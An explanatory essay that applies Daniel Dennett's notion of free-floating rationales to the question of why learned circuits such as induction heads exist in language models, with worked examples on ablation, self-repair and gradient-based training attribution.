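# Free-floating rationales as explanations of why learned circuits exist

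## Circuits, training and the question of why a circuit exists

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computations happen inside a trained neural network. They often explain a part of a network by saying that it is there because it reduces loss, which roughly means that the network predicts better with it than without it. No engineer put the part there, and neither the network nor the program that trained it contains a statement of that reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) used the term "free-floating rationales" for reasons that account for a design even though nobody ever represented them. Whether such a reason explains why the part exists depends partly on how training works and partly on what "because" means here.

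### Loss and gradient descent

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at every position the network assigns a probability to each token that might follow. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that start out random.

Training adjusts a network to lower its average loss over a huge body of text. The loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred.

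Training uses gradient descent, which takes a batch of text, computes the loss L on it, and replaces every weight w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as that one weight changes and η is a small step size. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss locally, and the process repeats with the next batch. Practical versions add refinements, but nothing in the rule refers to grammar, repeated phrases or any internal part of the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

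### The induction head

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and each layer adds to these vectors through two kinds of component. Blocks of neurons called MLPs work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that an attention head's work has two separable parts, which position it reads from and what information it moves.

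A circuit is a set of connected parts of a trained network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) formally define the network as a graph of components, with information flowing along the edges, and a circuit as a subgraph. The best-known circuit in language models is the one that Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer transformers without MLPs. It consists of two attention heads, one in each layer. Strictly, the term "induction head" refers only to the second head, but it is often used for the pair.

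A phrase from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the mechanism. The text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and the network has to predict the next token. For simplicity, each word and the full stop count as one token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |
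| Record of the token before | none | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The |

The first head produces the bottom row. At each position, it reads the previous token and adds a record of it to that position's vector. Position 3 now holds both "sat" and the information that "cat" came just before.

The second head matches the current token against the records at earlier positions. At position 9 the current token is "cat", which matches the record at position 3. The head copies the token at position 3, which raises the probability of "sat". If "sat" does come next, it matches the record at position 4, and the head raises the probability of "on". By repeating this operation, the circuit can reproduce a whole sequence.

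An attention head searches by computing a query vector for its current position and a key vector for each position it might read from. It attends most where the dot product of the two is largest. In the induction head, the query at position i reflects token i, but the key at position j reflects token j − 1, because the first head has copied that information there. The dot product is therefore large when token i and token j − 1 are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this backward shift of the key the central trick.

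It also explains why the circuit needs two layers. A head in the first layer can compare the current token only with the token it is looking at, not with what came before that one. Quanta Magazine (2022) illustrates the limitation with the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer network can predict "Smith" only if training has already stored an association between the two words in its weights. The induction circuit doesn't need that association. Elhage and colleagues tested this by feeding their network a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places.

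The two-step account is still an idealisation. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested it on one two-layer model by replacing the model's internal values with values from other inputs, using only replacements that should make no difference if the account is right. By that measure, the simple account explained 35 percent of the loss, and a slightly more general one explained 89 percent. The two-step account therefore seems broadly right, but real heads do more than it describes.

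### Ablation and checkpoints

If the account is roughly right, a network without these heads should benefit much less from repetition. Researchers can check this by ablation, which means switching off part of the trained network, or replacing its output, and seeing what changes. Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean the gain a network gets from having read the earlier part of a text. They measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In small transformers without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this gain. The researchers ran more than 50,000 head ablations, but none on their full-scale models, where the evidence that induction heads supply most of the gain is correlational.

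Ablation examines a network as it is now. To study how it got that way, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Olsson and colleagues compared dozens of checkpoints from each of several models. Early in training, the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats. Then, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. (A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in a text as early on.) Induction heads appeared during the same period.

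The change made some predictions worse. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the networks became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Since an induction head lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, any claim that it "reduces loss" has to be about a particular kind of text or the net effect over all text.

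Comparing checkpoints also shows that "this circuit" can refer to different sets of heads at different points in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads through the training of three language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. It found that, of all the heads that belonged to the circuit either when it first formed or at the end of training, only about a third belonged at both points. In one model, the two heads that were most specialised for the task at the start had lost nearly all of that specialisation by the end. In another, the circuit kept all its original heads and added more. Since the computation can persist while the heads that carry it out change, a reason for having an induction circuit may not be a reason for having these particular heads.

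### How it works and why it is there

The table above shows how the induction circuit works, but not why the network has one. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher who studies training, makes this distinction in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She says most researchers in the field study how a model works, "while I'm trying to figure out why it works that way."

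A mechanism answers one kind of why-question. For example, a network may predict "sat" because an attention head matched the second "cat" to the first and copied the token after it. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) separate this kind of explanation from an explanation of why the model developed the behaviour at all. They complain that most mechanistic interpretability neglects what they call the ultimate cause of the structures it finds. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes much the same criticism. The two papers are not quite independent, since Saphra co-authored the first and the second cites her.

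The original work on induction heads shows how questions about a circuit are usually divided. Elhage and colleagues describe what the heads do under a heading about their function, and how they work under another. They address why training produced the heads in an aside about a two-layer model. Most of that model's second-layer heads used stored associations of the "Doctor Smith" kind, and the researchers speculate that having a couple of induction heads in some sense "outcompetes" having a few more heads of that type. This is a claim about causes, since it implies that different possible uses of the same part competed during training and that one of them won. The description of the mechanism does not establish that claim.

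One can also learn something about why a circuit exists without knowing how it works. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that how often and how reliably pairs of tokens recur in the training text strongly affects whether induction heads form. Stating that result requires no knowledge of queries and keys.

People tend to infer why a circuit exists from how it works. Saphra's example comes from image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers kept such neurons from developing during training, although she says that seeing them tempts one to conclude that "clearly this is what the model needs to make good predictions". She thinks ablation at the end of training doesn't show why a neuron exists either. Switching off a neuron may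 ruin a model's French merely because that neuron interacts strongly with much of the rest of the network.

### Three stances and three verdicts

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies for predicting the moves of a chess computer, and all three apply to the induction head. From the physical stance, one predicts from the object's actual state and the laws of nature. For the induction head, that would mean following the electrical activity in the chips or, as a convenient stand-in, multiplying out the weights. In principle this predicts the output correctly every time, including any faults, but the calculation contains no mention of repeated phrases. From the design stance, one assumes that each part has a function and performs it. The head finds the earlier match and copies what followed, so "sat" will get a high probability. This prediction doesn't require looking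 at the weights, but it fails if the part malfunctions. From the intentional stance, one also assumes that the design is optimal, credits the system with information and goals, and works out the most rational thing for it to do. The network believes the sentence is repeating and wants to predict well, so it favours "sat". Dennett regards the choice between stances as pragmatic, and at this scale the intentional stance seems to add nothing to the design stance. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a short post that applies the stances to AI systems, makes the same point about whole networks trained only to predict text, arguing that nothing is added by saying such a network "wants" to minimise its prediction error.

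Most mechanistic interpretability work takes the design stance. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering, whether of an engine or a neural network, as taking the thing apart, forming hypotheses about each part's function, and testing them. The parts of an engine, or of Dennett's chess computer, got their functions from a designer, whom one could in principle ask. No one designed an induction head, so researchers assign it a function after studying the finished network, and it is a further claim that this function is also the reason the head exists.

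The usual way to take that step is to make a loss-reduction claim, which has the form "this circuit is here because it reduces loss on X". For the induction circuit, X would be text in which sequences of tokens recur. Even in this favourable case, X is debatable. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 40-layer model that passes their test for copying random sequences and also helps translate between English, French and German, so literal repetition may be too narrow a description of what the head is useful for.

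Such a claim could be a genuine explanation. The gain on repeated text would then be part of why gradient descent produced the circuit, and training on text that offered no such gain would have produced something else. More modestly, the claim could be reverse engineering from the design stance, which correctly describes what the circuit contributes and helps predict what the network will do, but leaves open how the circuit arose. At worst, it is a just-so story, a plausible purpose that somebody has attached to a structure after the fact without testing it against other accounts of the structure's origin.

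## Dennett's reasons that nobody represents

A loss-reduction claim explains a circuit by giving a reason that no engineer thought of and that the network does not represent. Dennett (1983) encountered reasons of this kind in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, where he recommended that people who study animal behaviour describe animals in terms of beliefs and desires, and use those descriptions to work out what to test. Sometimes the tests suggest that the animal is too simple to have had the reason attributed to it, so Dennett had to explain what status that reason then has.

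### The broken-wing display

Dennett's main example is a trick that plovers and many other ground-nesting birds play on predators. When a predator comes near the nest, the parent flutters along the ground as if it had a broken wing. The predator goes after what looks like an easy meal, and the bird leads it away from the chicks.

The bird's broken-wing display looks like deception. To show how much a real deceiver would need to know, Dennett wrote a soliloquy for the bird, a device he borrowed from the biologist Richard Dawkins. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) quotes it. The bird reasons that it can't protect its chicks, and that this predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. The predator would like to eat the bird, but will only try if it believes it has a decent chance. Evidence that the bird can't fly would convince it, so the bird should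 pretend to have a broken wing.

Dennett thinks it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. More realistically, the bird sees a predator and feels a sudden urge to do the dance. But even if the display is only a fixed reaction, the soliloquy still captures why birds have it, since the display evolved because it fools predators. Dennett asks who recognised this, if the bird and its ancestors did not, and answers, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He calls this the problem of free-floating rationales. He solves it by attributing the reason to "the evolving genotype", meaning the process of selection that shaped the bird's genes, instead of to the individual bird. He does so on the condition that the clever behaviour is no coincidence.

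He also thinks that such reasons help with prediction. Eye spots on moths' wings deceive birds, though nobody supposes that moths worked out this advantage. Where the only predators are bats, which hunt with poor eyesight, one should not expect moths to have eye spots. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a blog post about this passage, adds the example of ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The ants react to oleic acid, which corpses give off as they decay, and have no concept of death or hygiene. The post argues that if corpses gave off a different chemical, the ants would have evolved to react to that one. A commenter replied that the ants would more likely have evolved a different strategy. Neither had evidence, but the exchange clarifies what a free-floating rationale implies. If nest hygiene is the reason for the behaviour, then hygiene mattered to how the ants evolved and the particular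 chemical did not.

### Reasons that someone did represent

Dachshunds have short legs and some tomatoes have thick skins because breeders wanted them that way. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), Dennett asks whether anyone could tell such reasons, which the breeders represented, from free-floating ones just by examining the organisms.

Dennett imagines a world in which bioengineers have been intervening in evolution all along. Like car engineers, they worked out the reasons for their designs and acted on those reasons. Biologists in that world could detect the intervention if the engineers had left service manuals or a signature. (NovaGene, a company in Houston, had a policy of writing an approximation of its name, NQVAGENE, into the spare DNA of its products.) But engineers who wanted to stay hidden would leave no such evidence.

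The designs might reveal that the engineers made them. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can't make a design worse now in order to make it better later. If no series of small, harmless steps could produce a trait, that would suggest somebody had planned it. But the trait could also have arisen by a lucky leap, and Dennett doesn't know at what point one should stop believing in luck.

He then supposes that Martian biologists receive a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and must say which ones breeders have shaped. The Martians might get the hen and the Pekingese right, because the hen neglects her eggs and the Pekingese could hardly survive in the wild. But the swallow likes to nest in buildings, so it could pass for a pet. Greyhounds might share any feature that made the cheetah look wild, and in greyhounds breeders encouraged it. All the biologists he asked agreed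 that artificial selection leaves no sure marks.

Dennett concludes that we can confirm what a design is good for without knowing whether anybody intended it. He adds that the historical facts can't settle what the reason for a design is. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the 1983 paper, in which the power to deceive matters because it is why the display evolved. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere in the 1990 paper that talk of biological functions depends on "selection for". This is the philosopher Elliott Sober's term for the property that caused an item to be favoured, as opposed to properties that merely came along with it.

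The best way to reconcile these claims is probably to separate two kinds of historical fact. The reason depends on whether the benefit affected the outcome, because otherwise the benefit would be a coincidence. Who or what did the selecting, and the order in which the steps came, make no difference to the reason.

People who study neural networks have an advantage over the Martians, since they know how training works and can save checkpoints. But the thought experiment still applies to a trained network. Now that researchers understand induction heads, an engineer could write one into a network's weights by hand, and it might be hard to tell from a learned one. Both heads would do the same copying, and the copying would help prediction in both cases, but only the handmade head would exist because somebody had thought of that benefit.

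### "How come" and "what for"

Dennett later put the point in terms of two meanings of "why". *The Evolution of Reasons* (Dennett, 2014) distinguishes a "how come" answer, which describes the process that led to something, from a "what for" answer, which gives its purpose. His 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, uses the example of stone circles on Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, that look as if someone laid them out. Cycles of freezing and thawing are enough to produce the circles, so they have a "how come" explanation but no "what for" explanation.

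Dennett thinks natural selection starts with causes and arrives at purposes. The lifeless Earth had causes, including tides, seasons and repeating chemical reactions, but no purposes. Joseph Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, quotes the step Dennett considers crucial. Membranes protected some of the chemical cycles from disruption, which helped them last. Eventually there were things that were better at persisting and reproducing than the alternatives, and from then on there were reasons why their parts had the shapes they had. On this account, a "what for" answer is compatible with a causal explanation, and it applies where the causal process went as it did because of a benefit.

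Some readers suspected Dennett of believing in ghostly reasons that drift around in nature. He replied that free-floating rationales are no more mysterious than centres of gravity, which asteroids had long before there were physicists. Benzon is unconvinced, and calls the term a "useless reification". In his view the rationale is an idea in the observer's mind, and what exists in the world is a pattern of interaction between the bird, its chicks and the predator. But since he accepts the pattern, and says he has no problem with the rest of Dennett's passage, the disagreement seems to be mostly about the name. (Whether the reason adds anything to a full account of the causes is a more serious question.)

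Dennett's slogan for creatures that act for reasons they don't understand is "competence without comprehension". He illustrates it with the cuckoo in a 2019 conversation that Henry Shevlin published as *Interview with Daniel Dennett*. A cuckoo chick hatches in another species' nest, usually before the other eggs do, and rolls those eggs out. It then gets all the food its adoptive parents bring. The chick doesn't know why it does this, and its mother doesn't know why she laid her egg there. In his 2017 book, Dennett turns this into a rule that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if competence alone can explain what it does. Clatterbuck (2018) quotes the rule in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*.

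In the same interview, Dennett finds free-floating rationales well below the level of whole animals, in the reasons why the immune system does what it does and why motor proteins move as they do inside cells. These examples are closer to circuits than the plover is, because people are tempted to think that a bird knows what it is doing, but nobody is tempted to think so of a motor protein or an attention head.

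### Four test cases

Together, these texts set three conditions for a free-floating rationale. The design does some good, that good helps explain why the design exists, and the explanation doesn't require anyone to have represented the reason beforehand. Someone may work out the reason later, as biologists did for the plover.

| Case | Does it do some good? | Is the good a coincidence? | Did somebody's idea of the good help to produce it? |
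|---|---|---|---|
| A stone that rolled against a door and holds it open | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dachshund's short legs | Yes, they help it get into burrows | No | Yes, the breeders' idea |
| A plover's broken-wing display | Yes, it protects the chicks | No | No |
| An induction head | Yes, on text that repeats itself | Apparently not | Only in part |

The stone has no reason for being where it is. If the owner of the house notices that it's useful and leaves it there, it gains a reason for staying, but the reason is the owner's. Dennett describes artifacts whose purpose changes in this way, such as old irons used as doorstops and an obsolete mainframe computer that would make a good anchor.

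Breeders had a reason in mind when they gave the dachshund its short legs. Some of the dog's other traits may have free-floating rationales, which nobody represented. Dennett told Shevlin that domestication had made dogs more like people, and that this happened unconsciously.

The induction head is less straightforward because engineers chose the standard by which it does good. Ablation suggests that it helps lower the loss, which engineers wrote to measure success at predicting the next token. But they did not have in mind that copying the token after an earlier match would serve that goal. Similarly, a breeder who keeps only the fastest dogs has a reason for wanting speed, but may never have thought about hearts, even if the dogs' hearts get larger over the generations. The reason for the large hearts is free-floating even though the reason for the speed is not, and the same is true of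 the induction head and next-token prediction.

The table's entry under coincidence is "apparently not" because the evidence so far is indirect. If the heads exist because of their benefit, we would expect them to appear when they do and to depend on recurring tokens in the training text. But something else about repetitive text could be what produces them instead.

### Agents, designers and dispositions

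A free-floating rationale is easy to confuse with an agent's own reason. A mother who fakes a limp to draw an attacker away from her children has the reason that the plover lacks, and could tell us what it is. The same behavior can also have both kinds of reason. *Nature's Mind* gives the example of sex, which people may pursue for its own sake even though its biological function is reproduction. The post concludes that people who don't know the biological function may still have their own reasons for acting. By the same logic, even if a network represents goals, it could contain circuits whose reasons it does not represent.

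A designer's reason, unlike a free-floating rationale, can exist even when the design fails. Dennett imagines an inventor who tries to make a new kind of alarm clock and ends up with something useful only as a paperweight. The inventor still intended it to be a clock. A free-floating rationale involves no intention, so if the benefit never occurred, there was no rationale.

The last related concept is a tacit disposition. In another of Dennett's examples, a programmer says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. No line of the program contains that rule, and the habit results from the interaction of many other rules. As with a free-floating rationale, an observer can state the rule but the system does not represent it. But the rule only describes what the program tends to do. The habit need not be useful, and chess teachers generally advise beginners against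 it.

Describing a neural network's disposition doesn't establish the rationale for it, though the two are easy to confuse. "The network continues repeated sequences" describes a disposition, and it holds even when the result is a mistake, as when networks predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs" and the next word was "Potter". "The network has this habit because continuing such sequences lowered the loss" gives a rationale, and supporting it requires evidence about training as well as about what the network does now.

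### How gradient descent could "recognise" a reason

When Dennett says that natural selection "recognizes" reasons, he keeps the quotation marks because selection doesn't look for reasons. Useful variants arise by chance and leave more descendants, while the failures vanish. Anyone who sees only the survivors gets the impression that some intelligence picked them.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, also says that selection can only filter the variants that happen to arise, and that nothing guarantees the right ones will. He thinks human engineers differ only in degree, since some of them also adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he adds that any account of learning must repeat something like natural selection, or it will assume the intelligence it is meant to explain. He describes evolution there as hill climbing that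 discovers means and ends together and saves whatever looks like local progress.

Gradient descent follows the local slope quite literally. A much simplified induction head with a single adjustable weight, a, shows how this could amount to recognising a reason. Whenever the current token has occurred before, the head adds a to the network's score for token c, the one that came next last time. The network turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The slope of the loss is then

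∂L/∂a = p(c) − 1 when c does come next, and

∂L/∂a = p(c) when some other token does,

where p(c) is the probability that the network gives to c. If c comes next in a fraction f of these cases, the average slope is the average of p(c) minus f. Gradient descent raises a when this is negative, which happens when the copied token comes next more often than the network has been predicting.

Suppose the copied token is right 30 percent of the time, but the network gives it an average probability of only 10 percent. The average slope is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so training strengthens the copying until the average probability reaches 30 percent. If the copied token were right only 10 percent of the time, the average slope would be zero and training would not tend to strengthen the copying.

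The weight therefore grows because of the same fact that makes copying useful, although nothing in the training program calculates f or contains a concept of repetition. Dennett's account of natural selection seems to require no more recognition than this.

Natural selection discards the less successful members of a population, and the mutations it acts on arise without regard to what would help. Gradient descent instead revises one network and calculates each change from the loss. The simplified head also has its matching machinery from the start, whereas the second head in a real transformer depends on the first. The calculation therefore explains how training would strengthen a working circuit better than it explains how training would assemble one.

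### What Dennett said about trained networks

Dennett comments only briefly on deep learning in these sources. He told Shevlin in 2019 that its success had astonished him. He described trained networks as "epistemological fabrics" with amazing properties rather than as agents, and thought the interesting question was what people could make out of them. According to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of his 2017 book, he expected computers to become more competent but doubted that they would soon have genuine comprehension.

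A year after the interview, Dennett returned to the subject in *Comment on “Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?”* (2020), a reply to the philosopher Paweł Grabarczyk. Grabarczyk had argued that people don't really know their own reasons, and that working them out is as hard as reverse engineering AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Dennett answered that it isn't quite as hard, because people can question their own "cerebral deep learning systems".

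All these remarks are about whole systems. Dennett doesn't say in them that an individual part of a trained network has a free-floating rationale, so applying the term to circuits extends his view. The extension seems natural, since he applied the term to motor proteins.

### Rouse's objection

Rouse, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, agrees with Dennett that there are purposes in nature. But he thinks an organism has only one, which is to keep its own way of life going, in whatever form that takes. In his view, any method that works is as good as any other. He argues that this purpose is too unspecific to give an animal distinct reasons for particular behaviours.

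One of Dennett's examples is a prairie dog that dives into its hole when the shadow of a child's kite passes over. The philosopher Robert Cummins described the animal as mistaking the kite for a predator. John Haugeland replied that one could equally well say prairie dogs are easily spooked. Diving when a shadow passes benefits prairie dogs on the whole, which fits both descriptions.

Rouse thinks people are different because they take part in many practices, such as science, politics and games. Each practice has its own goals, which can conflict, so people have to explain and justify what they are doing. This makes it possible to distinguish three kinds of reasons, which Rouse accuses Dennett of conflating. The first are reasons why something happens, such as the reasons why a chemical bond forms. The second are reasons for doing something, which justify it, as avoiding capture justifies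 moving a threatened chess piece. The third are reasons to do it, which concern why the outcome matters, such as what winning means to the player.

Rouse also points out that evolutionary explanations are about populations. The gene variant behind sickle-cell anaemia persists because a single copy protects against malaria. That may be a reason for a population to include the variant, but not for any individual to have two copies, which cause the disease.

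Rouse suggests that Dennett could reply that only people can state an animal's reasons, but the reasons could have existed without people. Reasons would then be like the loveliness of a view, which doesn't depend on anyone looking at it, and unlike being a suspect, which requires someone to suspect you. Dennett's 2020 comment could be developed into a stronger answer. He distinguishes the social norms that interest the philosopher Robert Brandom, on whose work Rouse builds, from norms of engineering. Breaking a social norm is "naughty", and breaking an engineering norm is "stupid". Dennett considers engineering norms more basic, because the habit of holding one another to account must itself have evolved, and people can find it natural without knowing what it is good for. This is a reasonable account of where reason-giving came from, but it doesn't establish which description of the prairie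 dog is right.

Dennett would probably say that neither description has to be the right one, and that human reasons can be just as indeterminate. In the 1990 paper he recalls umpiring a baseball game and giving the signal for "out" while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he couldn't tell them. Dennett denies that there must be a deeper fact to settle such cases, and he says the same about what any artifact or organ is for.

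Rouse's point about unspecific purposes applies directly to neural networks. Training lowers a single number, and any way of lowering it by a given amount is as good as any other. So the purpose of an induction head may be as unsettled as whether the prairie dog made a mistake. The head could be for continuing literal repetitions or for something broader, such as matching similar contexts across languages. But researchers can ablate the head and see which predictions get worse. They can also train a new network on different text, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of prairie dogs. These tests would rule out many descriptions of the head's purpose, though more than one might remain.

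## What "it is here because it reduces loss" can mean

When a researcher says that a circuit "is here because it reduces loss on X", they could mean that the circuit lowers loss on X in the finished network, which ablating it would test. They could also mean that the circuit needed text like X to form, which retraining the network on different text would test. Or they could mean that X drove the updates that built the circuit, or that no other circuit would do the job as well.

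| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Current benefit | The circuit lowers the loss on X now | Ablation in the finished network |
| Training history | Updates driven by X built up the circuit's weights | A record of the updates and of the text behind them |
| Dependence | The circuit would not have formed if the training text had lacked X | Another training run, without X |
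| Optimality | No other available circuit would lower the loss on X as much | A comparison with the alternatives, or a proof |

None of the claims in the table entails the one below it. A free-floating rationale needs training history or dependence as well as current benefit. It does not require optimality, since a plover's display can protect the chicks without being the best possible trick.

### Current benefit

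A circuit's contribution on some text is the loss with the circuit ablated minus the loss with it intact. A positive contribution means that the circuit helps. Suppose that X makes up 10 percent of all tokens, and that ablating the circuit gives these results:

| Text | Share of tokens | Loss, intact | Loss, ablated | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 1.00 | 5.00 | +4.00 |
| Everything else | 90% | 3.05 | 3.00 | −0.05 |
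| All text | 100% | 2.845 | 3.200 | +0.355 |

The mean loss is 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 3.05 = 2.845 with the circuit and 0.1 × 5.00 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.200 without it, so the circuit reduces the mean loss by 0.355 nats per token. But if the small harm falls evenly on the other text, the circuit also makes nine predictions out of ten slightly worse, and "it reduces loss" is true only on average.

A large contribution on X doesn't show that the circuit is specific to X. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, from five language models. When they built the circuits out of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as ablating a different task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits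 and 5.4 with another. Most of the circuits shared the same MLP blocks.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for a typical example. To support a claim about X in particular, a researcher would need to show that the ablation harms X more than it harms other behavior, and that ablating other parts of similar size harms X less.

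### How ablation can mislead

The contribution is measured against a network with a part missing, which training never produced. Other components may compensate for the missing part and make its contribution look too small.

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Three attention heads help to write that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Ablating the three heads changed this gap by only 0.28 from its original 2.57 because eight backup heads took over, so the small change doesn't show that the three heads are unimportant. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

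*The Hydra Effect* (2023) had already reported compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might have explained why backups exist. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for several of their models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found this kind of repair for many heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head raised the correct token's score.

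Some of the repair, possibly 30 percent, involves no backup component. Before a transformer turns its final vector into predictions, it rescales the vector to a standard size. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

Ablation can also make a circuit look more important than it is. The researcher replaces the circuit's output with another value, which may give later components a combination of inputs that did not occur in training. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish the harm caused by deleting information from the harm caused by "spoofing", or feeding the rest of the network misleading information. They reduce spoofing by searching for the constant replacement value that does the least damage.

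For the median component on the Mary and John task, this optimal replacement did 11 percent as much damage as setting the output to zero, 18 percent as much as using the component's output on another random input, and 33 percent as much as using its average output. Damage here means how far the predictions moved from the original model's. Researchers often report it as one number, but it varies greatly with the choice of replacement.

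They could reverse the result in the worked example. If only 11 percent of the 4.00 nats on X came from deleted information, the ablated loss on X would be 1.44. With the other figures unchanged, the ablated mean would be 2.844, so the circuit would not reduce the mean loss.

Neuroscience has a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage the song recovers. The paper concludes that the effect of an intervention depends on both the part and how the rest of the system responds. An intervention can show that a part matters to a behaviour without showing what the part does.

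Even a perfect ablation would only compare the network with the same network minus a part. A network that had never developed the part would have used those weights for something else, such as the word-association heads that induction heads may have outcompeted. The 0.355 nats measure how much worse the finished network would do without the circuit, which may be much more than training gained by building this circuit instead of another.

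### Training history

The fact that a circuit now reduces loss by doing X doesn't show that training produced it because it did X. An induction head written by hand would be useful even though no training update had shaped it. The head that Olsson and colleagues found helping with translation is a more realistic case. Perhaps literal repetition drove most of the updates that formed it, and it only later began to help with translation.

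Repeating the ablation at earlier checkpoints gives more information, but of the same kind. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". Ablating them had no effect early in training but hurt performance later, though less in larger models, which had more redundancy. This shows when the heads became useful, but not which text made them useful.

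To find that out, one has to look at the updates themselves. Let g be the gradient of the mean loss L, meaning the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. Gradient descent changes the weights by Δw = −ηg. If the step is small, the change in loss is approximately each weight's slope times its movement, added up over all the weights:

ΔL ≈ g · Δw = −η(g · g) = −η‖g‖²

Here ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared slopes, so to this approximation the mean loss never rises. For the loss on X alone, with its own gradient g_X, the same reasoning gives

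ΔL_X ≈ g_X · Δw = −η(g_X · g)

This dot product can be negative, in which case the step that improves the average makes X worse.

Suppose a network has two weights and is trained on two equally large sets of text, A and B. The gradient is (2, 0) on A and (−1, 1) on B, so the overall gradient g is their average, (0.5, 0.5). The loss on A changes by −η(2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = −η. The loss on B changes by −η(−1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0. The mean loss falls by η/2, which agrees with the first formula.

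Since B gained nothing, one might conclude that B had no part in the step. But the second weight moved only because of B, as the slope on A for that weight is zero. Splitting the step into the two halves that A and B supplied makes this clearer:

| | Effect on A's loss | Effect on B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The half of the step from A | −2η | +η |
| The half of the step from B | +η | −η |
| Whole step | −η | 0 |

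Supporting a claim about training history requires a record of which text caused the updates, and a record of which losses fell does not show this.

Such conflicts are common in real language models. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 to 472 million weights and measured how far improvements on some tokens cancelled deterioration on others, from 0 for no cancellation to 1 for complete cancellation. The figure rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during an early period when progress slowed sharply. At 0.95, the average loss changes by only a twentieth as much as it would if the same changes in individual token losses all went in one direction.

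In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) use the dot product to estimate how much a training example lowered the loss on a test example. Each time training uses the example, they multiply the step size by the dot product of the two examples' gradients, then sum the results over training. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates for single steps correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. They note that the formula must change for training methods other than plain gradient descent.

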